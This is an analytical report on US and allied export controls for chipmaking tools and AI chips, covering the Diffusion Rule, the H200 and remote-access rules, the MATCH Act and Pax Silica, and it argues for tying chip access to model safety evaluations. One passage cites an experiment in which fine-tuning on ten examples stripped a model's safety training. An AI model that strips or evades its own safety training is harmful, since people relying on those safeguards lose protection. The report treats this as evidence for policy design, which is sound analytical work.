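These measures brought the lists of controlled items closer together, but the countries still decided on licences differently. American officials start from a presumption of denial, which makes the licence requirement close to a ban. Japan did not adopt that presumption, according to a July 2023 Reuters report cited by CSIS. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee that the deal did not bar Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories, as American rules barred Americans. He said it also did not blacklist particular Chinese chip companies or put special controls on sales to Chinese firms that make chipmaking tools.

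The Dutch and Japanese export control lists describe machines by technical features, such as how accurately a lithography tool aligns one layer of a chip with the next. The controls did not change the duties of Dutch or Japanese AI developers to test their models.

The delay also helped Chinese buyers. In June and July 2023 China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data. An alliance that announces its rules months before enforcing them gives the target time to stock up. Advance notice may matter less for safety tests, since stockpiling does not get a buyer around a rule about future models, but the buyer could still acquire enough chips to need no new licence for years.

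### What allied laws allow

| Type of control | United States | Allies with large chip industries |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can add items on its own | Generally can add items on their own |
| Named buyers | Entity List, including Chinese chip and AI firms | EU states must use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Purposes | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses and advanced Chinese chipmaking | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
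| Help from citizens | Can restrict support for advanced Chinese chipmaking | Export controls apply only to weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

The differences in the table, which come from CSIS's survey, exist because most allies built their export control systems around international agreements against the spread of weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, can take up to three years to add an item, and its founding document rules out controls aimed at a particular country.

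Allied governments often had more power than they used, however. The 2023 measures show that the Netherlands and Japan can control items outside the Wassenaar lists, although *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 commentary from the same think tank, CSIS, states that they cannot. The two governments must have hesitated partly for political reasons, such as reluctance to anger Beijing or to cost a national champion its sales.

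Companies can easily avoid a control that covers only exports of listed goods by making the goods abroad. In July 2019 Japan tightened licensing for three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved some production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. A safety condition on exported chips would be similarly easy to avoid if a developer could train its model in a neighbouring country.

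EU export law comes closest to regulating how a buyer uses technology in a provision on surveillance tools, which lets governments require a licence if the buyer may use them for repression or serious human rights abuses. Although a government could argue that an untested AI model is a similar danger to the public, the provision deals with a buyer's intentions, and a developer can release a dangerous model without intending harm.

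### American rules on foreign-made goods

The United States filled some of these gaps by applying its own law abroad. In October 2023 it began restricting some older ASML machines that Dutch rules did not cover. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the stricter rule for two of these models and regained control of their licensing, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

In December 2024 BIS turned this exchange into a general policy. It extended American jurisdiction to foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, and counted any chip made with American machines as American in origin, which CSIS concludes covers effectively every chip in the world. BIS exempted countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea. The rule therefore restricted South Korean sales of tools and high-bandwidth memory to China,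 though CSIS expected that South Korea might win an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

The arrangement works like the licensing benefits that the United States offered outside CoCom in the 1980s. A country may license its own exporters if it matches the American controls; otherwise, American officials license them. The arrangement costs the United States nothing and gives allies a reason to harmonise their control lists and licensing. But it requires them to match controls on machines and memory, so a country can be exempt without doing any AI testing.

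Pressure of this kind can have unintended consequences. In September 2025, BIS announced that restrictions on listed companies would also apply to any firm at least half owned by one. According to CSIS, the pressure helped lead the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple, older chips. China retaliated, and the chip shortage that followed shut down Honda plants in Mexico. The United States then delayed the ownership rule.

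### Chip 4 and the conditions on American subsidies

In 2022 the United States proposed a semiconductor group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which journalists named "Chip 4". Officials held a preliminary meeting online that September and a fuller one in February 2023. They discussed supply chain resilience, including early warning of shortages. South Korea was wary because China and Hong Kong bought about 60 per cent of its chip exports, and because Samsung and SK Hynix, its two large memory makers, had big factories in China. The four governments accepted no obligations, and the group never published a common control list, a licensing rule or an investment limit. Its agenda did not include the testing or use of AI.

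The American government got firmer commitments by paying companies directly. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. A company that took the money could not expand its advanced chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea by more than 5 per cent for ten years, though the limit was looser for older types of chip. Recipients also could not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations, and the government could demand its money back if a company broke the terms. Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC all accepted. The subsidy contracts thus harmonised investment limits without an agreement between the allied governments.

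Companies asking for more than $150 million in subsidies also had to explain how their workers would get affordable childcare. Childcare has little to do with keeping chips from China, so subsidy conditions can evidently cover a government's other priorities. The Commerce Department set no conditions on the safety of AI systems. Such a condition would have been odd for a chip factory, but it would be less odd for a subsidised data centre.

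In October 2023 the United States gave the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix validated end-user status for American tools, with no end date. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year, and it later replaced it with permission for one year at a time. In the acceptance model, r rose even though the buyers came from an allied country and had done everything the supplier asked.

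### What the controls cost American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what happens to American companies when BIS restricts their Chinese customers. They collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations by hand from three BIS lists and used a database of business relationships to match 92 of them to American suppliers. Of these suppliers, 176 were selling to a listed organisation around the time BIS listed it. The study compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

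The suppliers went further than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships in China. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared their goods would be resold to a listed company, or that BIS would list more of their customers.

The suppliers did not find replacement customers. Their number of American customers did not change, and customers in the European Union, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Australia did not make up a larger share of the total. The researchers found no shift of trade towards allies, which economists call "friend-shoring", within three years, so alliance membership alone did not create buyers for what the suppliers could no longer sell to a rival.

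One study examined 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS listed a customer of one of 156 suppliers. Within days, the supplier's share price fell by about 2.5 per cent after adjusting for market movements, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell compared with similar firms, and banks tightened their lending to them, but the suppliers did not significantly cut their capital spending.

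The $130 billion is a fall in market value in the weeks around each announcement, so it measures the losses investors expected, not what companies eventually lost. Most of the cases also predate October 2022, when the United States moved from restricting named firms to restricting a whole country's access to certain chips. The study is therefore strong evidence that suppliers drop customers and struggle to replace them, but weaker evidence of what today's controls cost.

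Models of the newer controls give different results. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours pro-innovation policy, simulates a break with the Chinese market in which American chipmakers lose revenue and may therefore spend less on research. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could make the United States better off.

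Demand for AI has since hidden much of the cost. China provided 27 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. Yet its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were a record €11.7 billion, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Allies may find controls harder to accept once the boom ends and fewer other customers want the same machines.

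### How Chinese factories replaced what they lost

Crosignani and colleagues also found that Chinese companies listed by BIS replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. Revenue rose at the companies' existing suppliers outside the United States that were not subject to American controls. The researchers cite ASML, which sold more machines to targeted Chinese firms for several years until the Dutch government stepped in. When allies do not share a control, its first effect is thus to move sales to them.

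Allied toolmakers' sales to China kept growing after 2022. A report by the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China (2025) found that the five largest toolmakers, three of them American, sold China about $38 billion of equipment in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. Most of this was legal, because the controls covered only some machines and some factories. Chinese firms bought whatever they still could while their government paid for substitutes.

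In December 2025 China required chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to CSIS's 2026 commentary. Chinese firms still make only about 1 per cent of the lithography equipment the country needs. In the same month, Reuters reported that a government-backed project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. China has progressed much faster in equipment for etching and cleaning wafers, which is simpler. Lithography limits how many AI chips Chinese companies can make for sale abroad.

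It is hard to establish how much of this substitution the controls caused. China was subsidising its chip industry years before October 2022, so some of it would have happened anyway. The controls probably sped it up by making foreign supply unreliable for every Chinese factory, including those that would have preferred to buy from ASML.

CSIS's commentary concludes that the United States should sell China more critical technology, because customers who depend on it can be influenced. Supporters of tighter controls reply that China uses imported chipmaking machines to build the industry that will end its dependence. China adopted the 50 per cent rule while still buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of foreign equipment a year, which supports the second view.

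### The satellite precedent

American satellite makers had a similar experience without allied controls. In the late 1990s, a congressional investigation found that American companies had given China rocket know-how while looking into failed launches of their satellites. Congress responded by classing commercial satellites as munitions from March 1999, so that even a sale to a close ally needed a State Department licence. American firms' share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from about 83 per cent before the change to about 50 per cent by the late 2000s, according to figures from the online journal *The Space Review* that *The Economist* cited in 2008.

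The French-led manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, which customers could launch cheaply on Chinese rockets. Its market share rose from 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004. American controls were only part of the reason, because European firms were improving anyway and satellite orders vary greatly from year to year. Congress let most commercial satellites return to ordinary export controls in 2013. By then European firms had learned to build without American parts, although American investigators found such parts in some of the satellites advertised as free of them.

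An allied supplier that does not share an export control can quickly take the business, as happened with satellites. Controls on chipmaking equipment are harder to design around, because ASML's machines contain American components and the December 2024 rule applies to any tool that contains a chip. But that rule also gives every foreign toolmaker the same motive Alcatel had to avoid American parts.

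### Where alignment stands in late 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April, would turn the informal bargain with allies into law. It would give countries that make advanced chipmaking equipment 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to match American controls. They would have to refuse sales of covered tools to all of China, except to existing foreign-owned factories, and stop supplying or servicing a list of Chinese chipmakers. If a country missed the deadline and diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to its exports.

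Under the Senate text, the Commerce Department could lift its rules once the country adopted equivalent ones, and would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened them. As a test of leverage, the bill generally controls a tool outside a core list, which includes the DUV immersion machines, only if no adversary makes a comparable one in volumes that could meet 75 per cent of adversaries' demand. The bill has a deadline, a check on compliance and a penalty for backsliding, which makes it a more complete design for making partners adopt a standard than anything CoCom had. It does not require AI testing, but a legislator could replace machine sales with AI evaluations and keep most of the structure.

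The senators also state that a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" is the best and most sustainable path, but the bill only asks officials to assess what those incentives might be. Dutch officials have reacted mainly to the threat. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". In early December Dutch MPs sent Congress a letter arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from other European governments. The Netherlands had joined an American-led chip pact in June, the same month that Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby against the bill, so it evidently wants to be in the bloc but does not want the United States to tell it what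 to do.

China has threatened the allies too. Its commerce ministry warned that the legislation would "severely disrupt the international economic and trade order", according to The Next Web. CSIS expects that retaliation would hit European companies as well as American ones. An ally therefore has to weigh the burdens of American jurisdiction against those of Chinese reprisals.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three chip measures that congressional leaders want to include in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. One measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips in foreign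 data centres. Negotiators softened another, the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban.

The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would apply to allies as buyers. The Commerce Department would have to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips had been diverted. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, reads the version that a House committee passed in March as letting the department choose between methods such as location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a smuggler could prepare for periodic audits. The audits would also give inspectors a reason to enter foreign data centres, but only to count chips.

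Congress had not voted on the defence bill by 4 December. Sjoerdsma told Dutch MPs that the MATCH Act might still fail, but that the cabinet was preparing for it to pass.

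## What the rules and declarations on AI access ask for

The controls on chipmaking machines contain no conditions about AI models. American rules on selling AI chips come closer, because officials justified some of them by the harm that advanced models could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, promised large quantities of chips to buyers that met "robust security and safety standards". Those standards covered buildings, networks, staff, customers and ties to China, but none required anybody to test a model.

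The table sorts the main conditions in the American access rules and partner declarations since 2024. "Political alignment" means conditions on whom a buyer deals with, such as a duty to remove Chinese equipment. Some conditions fit two columns. For example, a data centre that turns away a Chinese customer prevents diversion and also sides politically with the supplier.

| Text | Security | Safety | Political alignment |
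|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user programme for data centres, October 2024 | Physical security and cybersecurity standards | None | Disclosure of ties to governments and armed forces |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025: allied buyers | Promise not to pass chips on | None | Headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied countries |
| AI Diffusion Rule: validated end users | Protection of sites, networks, staff and model weights; regular chip counts | No tests, but a ban on uses that enable human rights abuses | No dependence on advanced Chinese chips; no Chinese control |
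| H200 rule for China, January 2026 | Customer screening, guarded sites, lab tests of the chips | None | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licences for data centres that sell large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | None reported | Pressure to drop large Chinese customers |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Cybersecurity measures in each package | None | Adoption of American technology |
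| *Pax Silica Declaration* | Cooperation to protect sensitive technology | A reference to "trustworthy systems" | Less dependence on unreliable suppliers |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | None reported | Preference for growth over strict regulation | A shared position on regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | A common way to identify and protect sensitive technology | None reported | Cooperation against economic coercion |

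A company that breaks an access rule can lose its supply or face penalties. The declarations only state what governments intend to do.

### Data centres approved in advance

In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme, which had covered only buyers in China and India, to data centres in other countries that needed licences for advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that BIS wanted high standards of physical security and cybersecurity in the buildings that house advanced AI systems.

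Validated operators had to let American officials review their records, including on site. An operator that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary licences, so applying carried little risk. The reward for good security was modest, because approval mainly saved time. Three months later, BIS greatly increased the reward by limiting what everyone else could buy.

### The quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

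BIS set its limits in total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. Dividing BIS's limits by that number gives the approximate chip counts below.

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Company from the United States or a listed ally, buying for use in those countries | No cap, after a one-time certification |
| Any one company elsewhere, placing small orders | 1,700 chips a year |
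| All ordinary licences for one country outside the list | 50,000 chips in total through 2027, or up to 100,000 if its government gave security assurances |
| National validated end user | 40,000 chips in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, for each company in each country |
| China and other countries under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

Companies from the listed countries could also become universal validated end users, which let a single approval cover their data centres almost anywhere. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single unlisted country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million chips could therefore place up to 250,000 outside the listed countries, but no more than 70,000 in an unlisted country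 such as India.

The eighteen allies were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Under BIS's two criteria for the list, a government had to have measures against diversion, and local firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests shared by the United States and its partners. Requiring developers to test their models did not improve a government's chances of being listed.

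The quotas made validation very valuable for countries outside the list. By 2027 a single validated company could own more than six times as many chips as its whole country could import under ordinary licences, and its chips did not count towards the country's quota. BIS wrote that it wanted the quotas to encourage companies to qualify. In the acceptance model, the quotas lowered V_B, the value of going without approval, so a buyer might accept more conditions.

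### What validated buyers had to promise

BIS used this leverage to set guidelines in nineteen numbered paragraphs, most of which dealt with security. Data centres had to meet the American government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either a 24-hour roving patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within fifteen minutes. It also had to vet staff, plan the safe transport and disposal of chips, and report twice a year how many chips it had at each site.

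The guidelines also required protection for model weights in transit and in use. Operators had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection to a powerful model. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. National applicants had to explain how they could prove that chips had stayed in the approved country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

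Several other paragraphs were about China. Validated companies could not have ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies, and had to show they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. They had to follow American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology even if they were not American, and report almost all Chinese shareholdings. A national validated end user also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington. BIS could withdraw the company's status if either government cancelled the arrangement, so a diplomatic dispute could end access even for a company that met every technical condition.

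### Did any condition concern safety?

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS meant to give access to buyers willing to accept "safety and security mitigations". Two of the nineteen paragraphs come close to a safety requirement. One made operators responsible for ensuring that nobody used American chips for human rights abuses or repression, including censorship and unlawful surveillance. The other required them to log usage, including calls to outside AI services and attempts to fine-tune models (train finished models further for a particular purpose). Such logs could help catch a customer using a model to plan an attack.

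Neither paragraph required the operator to find out what a model could do. Another paragraph barred validated companies from training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations outside the listed countries. BIS chose that threshold because officials expected models above it to make dangerous activities much easier. But the paragraph only controlled where the training took place, so a validated company could train a model above the threshold in Japan or Germany without testing it.

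The last paragraph of the guidelines stated that nothing in them prevented the intentional publication of model weights, which further weakened the case for calling the guidelines safety standards. A company could spend months on guards and network limits to stop thieves from copying a powerful model's weights, then put the same model on the internet, untested, without breaking its promises to BIS.

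BIS limited its new control on weights to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out open models because it judged that publishing weights helped small companies and independent safety researchers, and that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also knew of no open model above the threshold. BIS would normally refuse a licence to send the controlled weights to most countries, but companies from listed countries could store them almost anywhere outside China and other embargoed countries if they met the security conditions.

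The control on weights did involve some testing of models, but for general capability rather than resistance to misuse. A closed model was exempt if it was less capable than the best open-weight model, and the American AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would have helped to decide which was stronger by comparing general benchmark scores. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt, however dangerous both had become.

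President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the government to make American developers report the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold. BIS borrowed the order's definition of model weights and could have extended the reporting duty to foreign buyers, but it did not.

The rule can be read more generously as an attempt to gain time for safety work. BIS argued that spreading the most advanced models in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop protections before the weights and the largest clusters reached other countries. It set quotas for national validated end users to keep them about twelve months behind the frontier. Delay can improve safety if somebody uses the time to test models and fix problems, but the rule did not assign this work to anyone. A foreign operator that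 received chips a year later had no more duty to test than one that received them at once.

### How the Diffusion Rule ended

Nobody knows whether foreign companies would have accepted these conditions, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before exporters had to comply with most of it. The strictest security requirements were not due until January 2026. The rule is still good evidence of what an American government would ask for when it had a great deal of leverage.

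The rule also stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS had promised a replacement without saying what it would contain, and Morrison Foerster describes doubt in that period over which parts still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that the pause did not cover chips for companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there, wherever they operated, because that licence requirement predated the rule.

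### H200 chips for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its export policy toward China, the main target of its controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Exporters had to show that sales would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

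Chinese buyers had to screen their customers, protect their sites, and prevent barred organisations from using the chips remotely. The application also had to list remote users in China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. The relaxation covered only shipments from the United States to buyers in China. BIS still expected to refuse applications from Chinese companies that wanted the chips for data centres elsewhere.

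The rule required independent testing of the chips, not of AI models, before every shipment. A laboratory headquartered in the United States had to check a sample from each batch and confirm its speed, memory and connections. The laboratory could have no financial interest in the sale and needed the expertise to judge the exporter's claims. These requirements would also suit a laboratory that tested AI models, although chips are easier to measure because BIS has published the formula for total processing performance.

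The chips could then train or run any model that American law did not otherwise restrict. China is not a trusted partner, and its government would probably have refused American tests of its companies' models. Still, BIS evidently could write detailed conditions, including outside testing, for a sale it wanted to allow.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. That equals about 760 H100s. Operators must add up the computing at linked sites that share work, so they cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

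Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Exporters who know about the contract need a licence to send the centre additional advanced chips. If the centre cuts the contract to 700 chips, this control no longer applies. Whether it applies does not depend on how the subsidiary uses the chips, and the subsidiary could use the 700 to train a model that nobody tests.

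Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or may face restrictions on future exports. The control also covers chips that a centre bought for another purpose and later rents to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made contestable claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind, which operators had based on BIS's own advice that remote access was not an export.

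The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Purchases by companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports them. A Singaporean cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same city without one. American owners may well be easier to supervise for diversion, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and foreign governments may suspect that this was part of its purpose.

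BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Neither its announcement nor the law firms' accounts mention a safety condition. The announcement also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen this with a BIS rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). If control over the rules moves between departments, buyers will find it harder to predict the next rule.

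At the same time, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the licence exceptions that supported the quotas, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The US government thus dropped the most elaborate conditions it had written for trusted buyers but kept the legal power to write new ones.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, President Trump's alternative to quotas, invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips and servers, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it needs, such as loans or guarantees. By November 2026, companies had submitted 78 applications, and the government had chosen the first 33 packages.

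The executive order behind the programme requires cybersecurity and compliance with export controls, but no safety tests. Packages can still spread some safety practices, because a foreign hospital that buys an American model also benefits from whatever testing and filtering the developer has done. This benefit would depend on the developer's own policy, and the buyer's government would be no better able to check the model's safety. The benefit would be lost if the buyer switched to a different model on the same servers.

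Subsidies are nonetheless a convenient way to impose a safety condition, as the childcare requirement in the CHIPS Act suggests. Here the government could apply the condition to the American seller, which would avoid most arguments about sovereignty.

### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Published membership counts differ, partly because writers count different things. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, lists seven signatories at the December 2025 launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The think tank CEPA also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders. Kertai's list fits better with the Netherlands joining an American-led chip pact only in June 2026.

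Membership grew quickly around a summit that month. The European Commission signed for the European Union (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and ten new countries joined in the same week (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). Kertai counts 25 signatories by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The two counts agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed. Canada, one of the eighteen favoured allies in the Diffusion Rule, was not a member when Bean wrote.

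Joining Pax Silica requires little of its members. The text of the *Pax Silica Declaration* published by the Lithuanian government sets no deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties, and uses verbs such as "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". Signatories intend to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, screen investments, build trusted data centres and cables, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology.

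The closest thing to a safety provision is a statement that trustworthy AI systems are essential to the members' security and prosperity. The text does not define "trustworthy", and elsewhere it applies "trusted" to partners, networks and suppliers, in a sense that has more to do with ownership than with tests of a model's behaviour. In return, members will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which is well short of a promise to license chips.

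The money has so far gone towards the supply chain too. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system, beginning in Panama, that would use cryptographic records to verify what cargo shipments contain. Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce controls on AI chips. The system would strengthen verification, one of the five conditions, but only for goods.

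### The June 2026 statement on AI opportunity

At the June summit, governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. It had 35 signatories, ten more than the Pax Silica Declaration had by August. Kertai says it covers wider access to AI, faster development and deployment, and better digital infrastructure. According to MLex, signatories committed to policies that favor growth over strict regulation of AI.

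This is the only one of the texts that takes a position on how governments should regulate AI, and it leans against mandatory testing without forbidding tests. A government could argue that a short evaluation before release promotes growth by preventing an accident that would turn the public against AI. But a signatory that wanted the group to adopt mandatory evaluations would have to persuade partners that had already agreed to this text.

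The larger number of signatories does not prove that countries prefer light regulation to supply-chain commitments. The statement required little and came with the prospect of American technology, so a government might have signed it without thinking much about regulation.

### The San Francisco Declaration and Singapore

Ten members, including all seven founders, went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting the technology behind AI. No EU country signed, so the signatories do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes lithography machines. Taiwan, home of the largest maker of advanced chips, did not sign either.

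Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department release, reports that signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including materials and know-how, whose theft could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. They also agreed to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI.

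The last of these groups could discuss evaluations, since a model that helps criminals attack a power grid threatens the infrastructure that the declaration is meant to protect. However, the group's published description does not mention evaluations. The declaration's definition of sensitive technology also depends on who acquires it, so a dangerous model held by a trusted partner is not a problem under that definition.

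BIS announced its remote-access rule and the new licence requirement for Singapore on the same day as the signing. Singapore responded by reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Qatar and the Emirates are also subject to licensing, so three of the ten partners that promised to protect sensitive technology together need American licences to buy advanced chips.

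Requiring licences even in signatory countries can be reasonable, because a government can sincerely support export controls while smugglers operate through its ports, and a licence lets officials check individual buyers. But the declaration seems to offer a signatory no way to turn its commitments into easier licensing. In the 1980s, by contrast, Singapore could see which CoCom-style controls it had to adopt to earn more licensing benefits. CEPA makes a similar complaint about Pax Silica as a whole, calling its membership criteria unclear and its commitments vague.

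The list of ten signatories also shows how far American preferences have shifted since January 2025. Half of them (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) were not on the Diffusion Rule's list of favoured allies. A country that planned around either list had reason to doubt that the list would last.

### Should access depend on evaluations?

O'Keefe and Belfield, whose proposals would tie chip supplies to safety, give the basic case for adding evaluations, and the reasoning behind the Diffusion Rule supports it. BIS justified the rule partly by the danger that models would help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons and help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Guards and customer checks keep known enemies away from a model, but they don't stop an ordinary customer who turns out to be malicious. Testing whether models can give such help would address this danger.

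Senior American officials have argued against this kind of condition. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Oracle and the America First Policy Institute objected to the Diffusion Rule on commercial grounds, and a testing requirement would add to the burdens they disliked.

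Kratsios's objection applies to an international agency, which an American licence condition would not need. Vance's and Oracle's objections would apply to any costly requirement, but neither the American government nor the chip companies have objected to all conditions on AI exports. The Trump administration wrote a long list of conditions for the H200, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models. The disagreement is therefore more about which risks justify the cost of restricting access than about whether to restrict it.

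A practical difficulty is that chip buyers often don't develop models. A data centre owner rents machines to customers and may never see their models. BIS has already dealt with a similar problem by making operators screen customers and limit how much computing they sell to certain companies. It could also make operators include a testing duty in their contracts with any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing to train a model. The operator would collect a certificate from an outside evaluator without having to look at the model.

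The requirement would also have to cover changes to finished models. The Diffusion Rule let validated companies fine-tune the most powerful models with up to 25 per cent of the computing used in the original training. In the experiment cited by Gomes, fine-tuning on ten examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing, removed a model's safety training. A test before the first release would therefore miss much of what customers might do afterwards. Rules would need to specify which changes require a new test, and developers would dispute the thresholds.

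The hardest part is finding someone to certify the results. The Diffusion Rule relied on accredited assessors for data centre security, and the H200 rule on independent laboratories for chips, because established standards exist for both. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. A government could begin by requiring that specified tests be run and the results reported, leaving the release decision to the developer or its national regulator. This would improve safety less than a pass mark would, but it would give partners practice and a common set of results.

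A narrow reporting condition seems worth trying with companies that receive validated status or public money, because they gain something their rivals do not. It would make less sense as a condition on every small order, where a test could cost more than the sale is worth. The requirement would also have to apply to American developers to look fair abroad.

BIS is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so supporters of evaluations can propose such a condition.

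## June 2026: export controls applied to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied an export control to two finished AI models, and within three weeks their maker, Anthropic, had promised the US government more testing before future releases. American chip rules and partner declarations do not make anyone test a model. This is the nearest an American export control has come to producing safety requirements, but the company that accepted them was American, and the foreign customers who lost access had no part in the agreement.

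### Eighteen days

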